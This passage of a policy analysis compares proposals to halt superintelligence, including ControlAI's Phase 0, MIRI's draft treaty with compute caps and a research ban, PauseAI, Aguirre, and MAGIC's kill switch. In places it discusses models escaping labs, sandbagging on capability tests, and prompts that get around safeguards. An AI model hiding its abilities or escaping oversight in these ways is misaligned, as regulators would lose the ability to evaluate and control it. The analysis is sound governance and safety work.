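The word "able" in the condition is a problem because the skill that lets a model escape is largely the skill of finding and using security flaws, which companies also pay for to defend themselves. A regulator who applied the condition literally would have to forbid strong hacking ability in any model. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a later and shorter restatement of its policies, moves in that direction by listing hacking and automated AI research among the "precursors" of superintelligence to prohibit.

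Narrow systems that are already deployed could stay in use under these conditions, and so could a chatbot that runs on a well-guarded server with no tools. The strongest models of 2026 could not, unless the regulator accepted "constrained" in place of "unable". Those models work as agents with access to their users' email and browsers, so constraining them would remove much of what people buy them for.

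### No unbounded AIs

Like *The Compendium*, Miotti contrasts AI with bridges, whose limits builders know in advance. AI developers train a model and then look for what it can do, and he notes that people may still be discovering new abilities a year later. Nobody can tell whether a system breaks the other rules without knowing what it can do.

He therefore wants developers to be able to say in advance what a system will and will not do under stated conditions. Some developers of bounded AI can already do this. A cancer scanner that is trained only on medical images, outputs only text and cannot run code will not hack anyone. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is far more powerful, but it is also bounded because it outputs only protein structures.

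Under the policy behind the condition, nobody may deploy an AI without a valid safety case, a type of document long used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer typically prepares a safety case before a major decision such as a release, an independent party reviews it, and the decision-maker then receives it. Miotti and his co-authors would make safety cases compulsory and have the regulator make the decision.

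Miotti thinks people could in principle bound a general system short of superintelligence, not only a narrow one, although nobody has done it. In practice he would ask developers to rule out abilities that a country considers dangerous or illegal, such as help with biological weapons, and let them choose how. He suggests that a company might show that its model had never seen chemistry data and had not learned the subject some other way.

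That example is harder than it looks, because a general model that reads well could learn a fair amount of chemistry from a textbook that a user pastes into the conversation. The developer would therefore have to bound what the model can learn as well as what it knows. Even a bounded system, such as one that designs proteins, might still design a toxin. The condition makes a system's abilities known, but somebody must still decide which ones to forbid.

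This is hard to prove because tests can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails a test may have lacked the right prompt or failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Gideon Daniel Giftson T looked for weaknesses in all six Phase 0 policies during a June 2025 research sprint on ControlAI's plan. He judged the definitions vague and the policies on abilities technically unsound, and a reviewer of his project highlighted his point about sandbagging. Giftson proposed a stricter approach than the plan's, a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. Even with his changes, he didn't think anyone could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

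A year later, experts still had no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even AI's help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's (2026) comments on a proposed American framework for advanced AI. The framework called for a government body to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating.

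ControlAI's later plan changes the wording, requiring a company to demonstrate that an AI "will not use" forbidden capabilities "before they run it". Showing that a system will not use an ability is a lower bar than showing that it lacks the ability, so a model that knows how to do harm but reliably refuses could pass. The timing is stricter, because the requirement covers a company's private use as well as public release, and a model can escape from a laboratory before it is released. But testers can't learn much about a model that nobody has run, so either the regulator must allow test runs under guard or the proof must come from a theory that does not yet exist.

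Of the four conditions, this one would remove the most systems from the market. Every general chatbot on sale is unbounded in Miotti's sense, and few would meet even the looser version, which has a list of forbidden abilities. Scher and colleagues observed in 2025 that people could fairly easily write inputs that make the leading models produce what their developers try to prevent. If a prompt can get around a developer's restrictions, the developer can hardly claim that its model will not do something.

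### A limit on general ability

The last condition, that no AI may be superhuman across general tasks, would directly rule out superintelligence, whatever else goes wrong. Enforcing it requires measuring general ability, which Miotti acknowledges nobody can do. He says that without a science of measurement, people are only guessing whether today's systems are at the level of a cat, a dog or a human. He compares this to heat before anyone could reliably measure temperature.

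ControlAI therefore falls back on computing power as a proxy, and would require developers to get a licence to train models above certain amounts of it. Miotti calls this the best proxy available but warns against relying on it alone, for two reasons. First, researchers found in 2022 that they had been dividing computing power badly between model size and amount of data, and a better division (the "Chinchilla" scaling laws) gave much better models for the same computing power. Second, OpenAI's o1 gained much of its ability by using more computing power while answering a question, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

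Uneven ability is a further difficulty. AlphaFold is superhuman only at predicting the shapes of proteins. A general system could likewise be far better than any human in some fields and mediocre in others, with no obvious point at which it becomes superhuman at general tasks. It might become dangerous well before it overcomes its last weakness, particularly if it is strong at AI research.

Deployed systems could remain available more easily under this condition than under the ban on unbounded AI, because none of them is a superintelligence and a regulator could license models already in use when the law takes effect. The condition would stop their successors.

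### Banning abilities or banning training

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues would instead prohibit training above a fixed amount of computing, put medium-sized training under inspection, and ban research that makes general AI more capable. They don't ask developers to show what a model can't do. They take this approach because the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous ability will appear, which also worries Miotti. Miotti and his co-authors would require developers to solve this problem before proceeding, while Scher and colleagues assume it will last and would stop the training.

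The contrast isn't total, since Phase 0 also includes licences based on computing. But it makes Phase 0 much stricter about systems already in use, and MIRI's agreement stricter about future work. MIRI's agreement would let people keep their existing models, so someone who relies on a chatbot at work would notice little. Phase 0's conditions on breaking out and on unbounded AI, read literally, would take that chatbot away. Phase 0 would let a human researcher invent a better training method, provided that no found system gives considerable help. MIRI's agreement would forbid that work whoever does it.

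MIRI's limits on training are easier to check than Phase 0's limits on ability, because an inspector can count the chips in a building and calculate the most computation they could have done. Barnett and colleagues estimate that governments could define computing thresholds with no technological hurdles, while thresholds for dangerous abilities still need significant effort. They are MIRI staff and so not neutral on the question, but the Institute for Security and Technology's complaint about missing tests supports their estimate.

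MIRI's ban on research has no such advantage. Barnett and colleagues give it the same middle grade as thresholds for abilities, and no instrument can detect research ideas. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which would be easier because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. In one respect, a general ban is simpler to police than ControlAI's. Inspectors who found a forbidden new training method in use would have found a violation. Under Phase 0, they would also have to establish how much of the method an AI had written, which they could not tell from the finished code.

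Both plans become harder to enforce as models improve. In 2025, Scher and colleagues argued for acting early because once somebody has trained an AI that can largely automate AI development, governments must control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more invasive. Now that OpenAI uses AI to speed up its own research, letting people keep their existing models is a risky concession, and ControlAI's ban on using AI to improve AI addresses a risk that limits on training don't.

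## Limits on computing power and on AI research

Most of Phase 0's conditions depend on knowing what an AI can do, which nobody can measure reliably. Computing power is much easier to measure, so every plan with detailed rules limits it in some way. *A Narrow Path* limits it through training licences.

In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre points out that hardware, unlike software, can't be copied for almost nothing, sent abroad in seconds or changed at will. He compares large amounts of computing to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Very few firms can make the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the machines that etch them.

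A developer can also calculate the total computing power a training run will use before it begins. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as one of several reasons for capping computing power, which the team adapted from *Training Compute Thresholds* by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), a study for the European Union. MIRI's drafters would rather limit AI systems' abilities directly, if anyone could predict them. They compare their cap to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The numerical limit left the two governments less to argue about than a ban on bombs considered too destructive would have.

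Computing power is only a rough guide to a model's ability, though. A model trained on good data with good methods can beat one that used more computing. Counting operations also requires rules, because a chip can do roughly twice as many per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, which modern training mostly doesn't use. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so that developers gain nothing by switching formats.

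### The figures

The plans differ by a factor of a thousand in how much computing power they would allow for training. Each sets a lower threshold, above which developers must report or get permission, and an upper threshold that nobody may cross. Aguirre would also limit how fast an AI may run.

| Plan | Reporting, licence or oversight | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023 | Regulation above 10^21 FLOP | Developing, possessing or using a system above 10^24 FLOP |
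| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Licence to train above certain amounts of computing | Systems that break Phase 0's conditions on ability |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Approval for training models above a certain size, such as 10^9 parameters | Training above 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or GPT-4's ability, unless its safety can be guaranteed |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Reports above 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP/s in use | More than 10^27 FLOP behind any output, or more than 10^20 FLOP/s in use |
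| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Oversight above a compute threshold | Unsafe training, once safety institutes judge AI too close to loss of control |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared facilities | New training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 FLOP |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Post-training is any training after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

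PauseAI's row comes from the October 2024 version of its proposal. In another version, PauseAI asks for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", without naming a model or a number. That wording would stay current longer than a comparison with GPT-4, but a government couldn't enforce it without choosing a number.

Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is twice PauseAI's limit and 20 times MIRI's. At PauseAI's limit, a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" would have covered GPT-4 itself. Some models trained with much less compute also exceed MIRI's limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its successor R1 about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and MIRI estimates that a training run at its limit costs around a million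 dollars. The newest models are hard to compare because companies publish so little about their training.

Existing law is far more permissive. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and a 2025 California law starts at 10^26. Neither law bans models above its threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. MIRI's agreement would ban training any of those that didn't yet exist, except by special permission.

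Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP was larger than any training run when he proposed it in March 2025. At the price MIRI gives, a run of that size would cost about a billion dollars. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a company training at a tenth of the cap would reach it in about 18 months.

He could set the cap high because he uses it only to prevent runaway superintelligence. He admits that a cap is imprecise, since computing power is only a proxy for ability and ability only a proxy for risk, and that it would have to be quite low to prevent a dangerous AGI. For AGI he relies mainly on liability law. A company that built an AGI would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could show that the company was careless, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Regulators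 would later add licences. A company could therefore legally build an AGI below the cap if it could guarantee that the AGI was controllable. MIRI's agreement would not allow this at any level of liability.

The oldest plan, by Miotti and Wasil, is the strictest on existing models. It would have prohibited the possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP, which in 2023 included GPT-4. MIRI chose the same threshold but applies it only to new training. Its drafters think it's too late to recall models that anyone can download, so they set a separate threshold for post-training to limit how much people can modify them.

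### Why MIRI chose such a low limit

MIRI describes its figure as a gamble. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research unaided. The best forecasting tool is the set of scaling laws published in 2020, which predict how well a larger model will guess the next word in a text, but not which real-world abilities come with a given score. These laws also apply only if methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

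MIRI's drafters compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. They thought the leading models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close. They also expected any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a better model. A limit set at the 2025 frontier would therefore have been too high by the time it applied.

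A critic can accept that the dangerous level of computing power is uncertain and still doubt MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. One reader of MIRI's explanation thought it possible that someone could build superintelligence with as little as 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could supply in a little over a day. If so, governments couldn't enforce a low enough cap, and the reader thought that plans shouldn't depend on one. Another objection is political, since legislators who regard 10^26 as the frontier will find 10^24 extreme. MIRI's drafters accept that a limit set too low would waste a great deal of value, and say they would change the figure if better evidence appeared.

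The agency that runs the agreement could permit larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written approval before ordinary runs between 10^22 and 10^24 could begin. Under Article IV of the version that accompanies MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 30 days of silence from the agency counted as approval, although the agency could extend the deadline. The later draft is stricter and gives either government a veto over the other's medium-sized AI projects.

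### A worked example with sixteen chips

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them need about 625,000 seconds, or roughly a week, to reach MIRI's monitoring line of 10^22 operations. The banned level is a hundred times higher, so the same chips need about two years to reach it. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and 730 days by assuming that the chips use 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic.

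The agreement leaves groups of up to 16 chips alone. Few individuals own even that many, and anyone who tried to reach 10^24 FLOP with them would have to keep the work secret for two years, during which MIRI thinks somebody might notice. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do the same work in under three hours, so the limit on training would do little unless governments knew where the large clusters were. To stop people from joining several small groups into a big one, the agreement counts chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place or if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is well beyond an ordinary internet connection.

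The weak spot is post-training. Sixteen chips can reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, and a run that short is much easier to hide than one lasting two years. Someone starting with a powerful model that was free to download could improve it a good deal in that time. The drafters would forbid doing this without permission, but inspectors who weren't watching the chips would have no direct sign of it. As drafted, the limit also applies to each run separately, so negotiators would need to decide whether two runs on the same model count as one.

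### What better methods do to a fixed cap

Suppose the legal limit stays at 10^24 FLOP while training methods become three times as efficient every year. After five years, a developer at the limit could train a model that would have taken 3^5, or 243, times as much computing at the start. That is 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 12 times the computing used to train GPT-4.

The same calculation in reverse gives a worse result for inspectors. A model that once needed 10^24 FLOP to train would drop below MIRI's monitoring threshold after slightly more than four years. After five years, it would need only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and sixteen H100s could train it in three days.

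Several people have separately made estimates close to the threefold figure, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, and a study comparing the prices of open models found about threefold. But these estimates don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts progress in pre-training at several times a year but warns against trusting the specific numbers.

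Algorithmic progress could be much faster. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a MIRI researcher compared the computing used to train each model with its score on a set of benchmarks, then worked out how quickly the computing needed for each score was falling. One way of averaging gave 60-fold a year and another gave 16-fold. The researcher forecast a rate of about 20-fold for the next year, with an 80% chance that it would be between twofold and 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would drop below the monitoring line in about 18 months.

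One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought this estimate was too high because it measures benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a model better at everything. The commenter also thought threefold was too low, because estimates of that kind cover only a model's main training run, not post-training or what small models learn from larger ones. If the commenter is right, the gap between the two figures comes largely from techniques that a limit on the main run doesn't restrict.

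All these rates come from years in which companies kept buying more chips to test new ideas. Under a strict cap, researchers could run fewer large experiments, and progress would probably slow even if nobody banned the research. How much it would slow is unknown, so the figure of 243 is better read as an illustration than as a forecast. A plan that depends on a fixed cap for 20 years would still fail if progress slowed to a third of its present pace, because a threefold gain every three years compounds to a factor of about 1,500 over two decades.

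Better chips add to the problem. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of chip performance fell by about 30% a year. PauseAI warns that people may eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware.

### Other ways round a cap

A developer who can't train a bigger model has other options, such as using more computing power when the model answers a question, as OpenAI did with o1.

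Another way around the limit is to combine models. A company could train several systems just below the limit, each good at something different, and connect them to work together. Each system would be legal, but the combination may be as capable as a system the law forbids.

The third option is distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs. The small model needs far less computing to approach the large one's performance, because the computing-intensive learning was already done when the large one was trained. MIRI's agreement would let people keep their existing large models, which would be well suited to this use.

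Aguirre tries to close all three gaps by changing what the limit counts. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* define the computing behind an output as every computation that could have changed it, including the training of every model involved. A distilled model's total therefore includes the larger model's training. If a company trains a small model with 10^24 FLOP on text from a model that took 9 × 10^26, the small one counts as slightly more than 9 × 10^26, close to the limit of 10^27. Three connected models of 4 × 10^26 each add up to 1.2 × 10^27, so their joint output would be illegal although each model is within the limit.

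The cap on running speed limits computing at the time of use. It is generous, since at 10^20 FLOP/s one AI system could use roughly 100,000 H100s at once. Aguirre counts the computing that affects each output, so copies of a chatbot serving unrelated customers would count separately, while copies working together on one problem would count together. That distinction is sensible because he is concerned about a single system thinking very fast, not a popular product.

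The total is also hard to count because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI. A company that trains on web pages is learning a little from many other companies' models, and a strict reading of the definition would add all their training to the total. Aguirre stops the count wherever a person has significantly changed the material, and leaves out failed trial models that people discard. Somebody would have to decide what "significant" means, and a company near the limit would have a strong reason to pay people to make small edits.

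MIRI's draft agreement has no equivalent of this sum. It limits each training run and deals with distillation indirectly. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could write that list to exclude training on another model's outputs. Smaller runs would need no approval, so they would escape that check. The draft would not limit heavy computing during use, because MIRI judged in 2025 that existing models weren't capable enough for it to matter much.

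### Lowering the cap

Limits on computing power can be lowered as AI methods improve. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty states that dangerous systems will need less computing power over time, and it would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his caps, or raise them if it became safe to do so. MIRI's agreement allows the fastest changes. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of its technical body could change a limit immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the governing council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

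At threefold a year, a limit set at an annual meeting can be up to three times too high by the next one, which may be tolerable. At 20-fold a year, the error can reach 20-fold, which isn't tolerable, and the 30-day power starts to look necessary.

Lowering the cap works only for a limited time. To keep the same protection after five years of threefold annual progress, governments would also have to cut the permitted cluster by a factor of 243, from sixteen H100s to about a fifteenth of one. That is less computing power than a high-end gaming card has, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it's certainly not morally desirable. They conclude that governments must slow the progress itself by restricting research.

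### MIRI's ban on AI research

The ban covers four kinds of work:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they'd make it significantly more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training AI across scattered computers outside the monitored facilities, or of getting round the limits on computing
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The list includes chips because a data centre with more efficient ones uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, could be added if one seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

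A research division would sort restricted work into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work under supervision. Governments would have to prevent "prohibited" work and could not help with it in any way, including by funding, publishing or teaching it. Research on particular applications would stay legal, and the drafters want to encourage it. A team could develop an AI that reads scans, finds new drugs or models the climate, as long as the work didn't make AI more capable in general.

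Scher and colleagues give three reasons for going this far. The first is that the steady improvement described above would eventually bring dangerous AI within reach of ordinary computers. The second reason is that progress sometimes jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at threefold a year. Governments could see steady progress weakening the agreement and respond, but a jump might come without warning. The third reason is that someone may find a very different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips. They note that people learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

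Anyone who accepts the goal of a decades-long halt has to say what happens to AI methods in the meantime. The drafters say the ban follows from that goal and that they aren't enthusiastic about it.

Each country would have an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. International staff could interview people who used to do restricted work, check where they are employed and place auditors in organisations that once did AI research. Article IX of the version published with MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have monitored researchers' "whereabouts", a word the November draft omits. The number of people involved depends on how wide a range of workers a government monitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, 70,000 people at the main AI conferences and a million employees at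 the main chip companies.

They also propose paying AI researchers who lose their work. Their model is a centre, funded by the United States and others after the Soviet Union collapsed, that kept former weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

### Objections on freedom of research

The drafters concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the American law on nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone at a private company. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would almost immediately raise the same question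 and would affect many more people.

The nuclear comparison is weak in another way. Few people outside government laboratories ever needed to know how to design a warhead. Machine learning is a large public field whose researchers routinely share papers and code, and a method that improves a medical model may improve a chatbot too. The drafters also cite the American export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. Those rules are a better comparison, since cryptography was also a widely useful subject based on mathematics and code. But the government eventually gave them up, which shows that such controls are legally possible for a time but hard to keep.

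The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, is the most attractive example for MIRI's drafters because the scientists chose the limits themselves. But Asilomar ruled out only a few experiments, while MIRI's ban would stop the main line of work in AI. The drafters hope the ban would do almost no damage outside the field but accept that it might have to be "somewhat broad" within it.

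Researchers would also struggle to know what is forbidden. The test is whether work would materially advance towards superintelligence, and the drafters say elsewhere that nobody knows what would. A division of the technical body would therefore draw the boundary, and the head of that body could change it immediately for 30 days. A researcher might begin a lawful project and find it prohibited a few weeks later. Cautious universities would probably stay well away from the boundary, so the ban would stop more research than it formally covers.

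This affects safety research too. Training models on human feedback, which grew partly out of alignment work, also helped turn language models into useful chatbots. The draft lists medicine, robotics and climate science among the permitted fields but not alignment, although the purpose of the halt is to give alignment research time. The division could permit alignment work, but a plan that needs decades of it would be safer if it specified how researchers may do it.

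Critics also worry about giving governments a list of scientists to watch. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could abuse these powers, but reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a poor one to someone who doesn't, because they would see the surveillance as a certain harm and the concentration of power as a remote risk.

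Some research would also escape the ban. The drafters expect spies to notice large secret projects but admit that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. The list of approved techniques would partly help, but only for monitored runs. MIRI's second gamble is that no method researchers discover in secret will produce superintelligence with less than 10^22 FLOP. This gamble gets riskier as existing models become able to do AI research.

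### What the other plans ask of researchers

No other plan here goes as far. Miotti and Wasil's treaty defines algorithmic improvement and lists it as a reason to revise the limits, but no article prohibits it. The treaty would separately prohibit AGI and superintelligence, however little computing they took. In principle that covers a system built with little computing through a new method, but a government would need to recognise such a system, and before it was finished the only visible sign might be a modest amount of computing. By 2024 Miotti had moved some way towards MIRI's view with the ban on AIs improving AIs, which would still allow human researchers to improve them.

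PauseAI's proposals come closest to MIRI's. It suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of new training algorithms and of techniques that make existing models more powerful in use, comparing this to existing bans on some kinds of pornography. It also suggests limits on hardware, including chip design, the machines that etch chips, and new technologies such as photonic and quantum computing. These are long-term ideas in a short document, and PauseAI doesn't say who would enforce them. A ban on publication is also weaker than a ban on research, because a company could still invent a better method and use it privately, and outsiders would know less about what it could do.

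Aguirre would forbid a few kinds of development that he considers dangerous in themselves, such as AI that replicates, evolves or improves itself without human control. He would let other research continue, accepting that it could make a limit on computing less effective. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, the limit would not be useful for very long. Governments would then have to rely on rules about risk and ability, which raise the measurement problems that a computing limit was supposed to avoid. He still thinks the time gained would be worthwhile.

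## The international institutions proposed

The detailed roadmaps all give an international body at least part of the work of setting limits on computing power and research, changing them as methods improve, and responding when a government ignores them. They disagree about which countries get a vote, and even more about whether anyone may continue research that everyone else must stop.

### MAGIC, one laboratory for the world

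In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an institution that would hold a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. They compare it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and to ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in France, because both keep scarce equipment in one place. MAGIC's members would make every rival project illegal, whereas no treaty forbids a country from building its own collider.

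One reason for the monopoly is that supervisors would have to watch the training and be able to abort it, which is easier in one guarded building than in dozens of companies. Hausenloy and colleagues think that checking a system only after training, as under some proposed rules, is too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. They point out that governments control biological weapons without waiting for anyone to make one. The other reason is that safer designs will probably perform worse for a given amount of computing, so the unsafe ones would win in an open market, whereas a laboratory without rivals could work more slowly.

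Outside MAGIC, member countries would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and would check one another's enforcement. According to the proposal, this should need no new monitoring within a country, since cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run. But some of these companies, including Google, also develop AI, so in practice someone else would have to check their training runs.

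Scientists at MAGIC would start with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and try to redesign them so that people could understand them and know their limits. MAGIC would slowly build more capable systems only after it had matched existing abilities with a provably safe design. If it couldn't prove safety, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. A MAGIC founded in late 2026 would have to start with far more capable systems, which it would need to get from the companies that own them.

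The authors expect the first results to be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, and perhaps medical advances, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. General systems that could automate much of the economy would come later, and members would divide the gains.

Security at MAGIC would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo checks on their private lives, face prison for disclosing secrets and accept limits on later employment. The site would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can be kept, since its purpose stayed hidden from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union,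 and MAGIC would deliberately recruit scientists from rival countries.

According to the proposal, MAGIC's safety research could also be dangerous in the wrong hands. For example, a method that makes AI safer by getting the same ability from a smaller opaque model would produce a much more powerful system if applied to the largest models. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. This would keep dangerous findings secret, but it would also prevent outside scientists from checking MAGIC's safety claims.

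The United States and China could found the consortium with a few supporting countries, promising from the start that every other nation could join. Membership wouldn't bring access to the research, because the aim is for many countries to join the ban but few to take part in the laboratory. The proposal leaves aside political feasibility. It also gives no voting rules, so a small country would know what it was giving up by joining but not how much say it would have.

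### MAGIC's emergency powers and the test for dangerous experiments

In *Taking control*, Miotti gave the consortium more regulatory powers. It would set and update the level of computing above which nobody else may train. It would also certify the national regulators who judge projects that fall below that level but are still risky. Before starting such a project, a developer would have to show that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.

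Miotti's examples of suitable evidence are demanding. A developer might show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that it can keep particular facts from the system, or that breaking the system's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. He says that AI experts don't know how to show affirmative safety and calls this concerning. Unless regulators accepted weaker evidence, the requirement would effectively be a ban until someone learned how to meet it.

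MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", an emergency procedure in which officials monitor AI development for signs of catastrophe, raise an alarm if the risk passes an agreed level, and then halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would rehearse this every few months. In Miotti's example of a rehearsal, the scenario is that a new prompting technique lets people use ChatGPT for highly dangerous cyberattacks. Officials contact OpenAI and take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes, which would show how long a real shutdown would take.

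This is the most practical part of the plan, since one government could set up the procedure without a treaty, and Miotti wanted one to do so. But it works only on systems that run on known servers, because nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

Miotti would let MAGIC itself build powerful systems once "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. The people who wanted to run an experiment would therefore help to judge whether it was safe. Miotti criticized AI companies' voluntary policies because each company decides for itself how much risk is worth taking. An international laboratory with no outside regulator would have much the same problem.

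### GUARD and the other institutions of Phase 1

*A Narrow Path* made the joint laboratory part of a longer sequence. National regulators would first enforce the Phase 0 prohibitions. Phase 1 would then add an international oversight body, a joint laboratory called GUARD and a means of settling disputes between countries. These are meant to keep the controls from collapsing if rival powers stop trusting one another or if a state or private group goes ahead alone. Once that system is stable, Phase 2 would turn to the science of measuring intelligence and to AI that people can control.

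One reader of the announcement described *A Narrow Path* as a version of the Manhattan Project for AI that focuses on long-term international stability and bans competitors. The reader thought companies might accept the plan more readily if GUARD could raise money as they do, by selling shares and subscriptions to its models.

That might soften the industry's opposition, but it would weaken the case for GUARD. Hausenloy and colleagues note that connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computing power make it more capable and more attractive to customers. A laboratory that depended on sales would have a constant reason to do both, and its shareholders would press it to hurry.

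The MAGIC paper has no procedure for settling disputes, so adding one is an improvement. Without one, a government that suspects another of cheating can only put up with it or retaliate. A joint laboratory would also cause disputes that a plain ban would not, such as over whose scientists get in and which country receives a valuable result first.

Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, had already proposed a Joint AI Safety Laboratory in a separate draft treaty. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only the laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and no one, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. MAGIC, by contrast, could keep expanding as long as its managers and the world's leaders were satisfied.

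### Agencies that would license other people's research

PauseAI wants an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The proposed agency would approve large training runs before they begin and models before their release. It would also hold regular meetings about progress in safety research, but would not build AI itself.

The IAEA is a misleading model for the agency PauseAI proposes. IAEA inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, but a government doesn't need the IAEA's permission to build a nuclear power station. PauseAI's agency could veto commercial products, which makes it more like a global drug regulator. One suggested threshold for approval is a billion parameters, which OpenAI's GPT-2 exceeded in 2019 with 1.5 billion. The agency would therefore have many models to review, and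 might spend most of its time on ones that nobody worries about.

PauseAI wants every member state of the United Nations to sign its proposed treaty, but gives priority to the United States and China, then the European Union. Universal membership is a reasonable hope, but the treaty should not have to wait for it. Every country eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but the last did so in 2009, 22 years after governments agreed on the text.

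PauseAI argues that a superintelligence would be too powerful for any single company or country, and that people should build one only under strong democratic control. Its proposal does not name an institution that would exercise that control. If the alignment problem turns out to have no solution, PauseAI would never allow anyone to train a superintelligence.

Aguirre gives international institutions less to do. Apart from the agency that would adjust his caps on computing, he relies on regulators and courts, and he doesn't propose moving research into a joint laboratory. Courts already exist, so a country could start before the rest of the world agreed. But lawsuits normally follow harm, and nobody could sue after human extinction, so liability can deter companies only if they and their insurers take the danger seriously beforehand. Aguirre's caps on computing are meant to cover the case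 where they don't.

### A treaty that waits for the safety institutes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would build on the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test advanced models. Scholefield and colleagues designed the treaty after reviewing other people's proposals.

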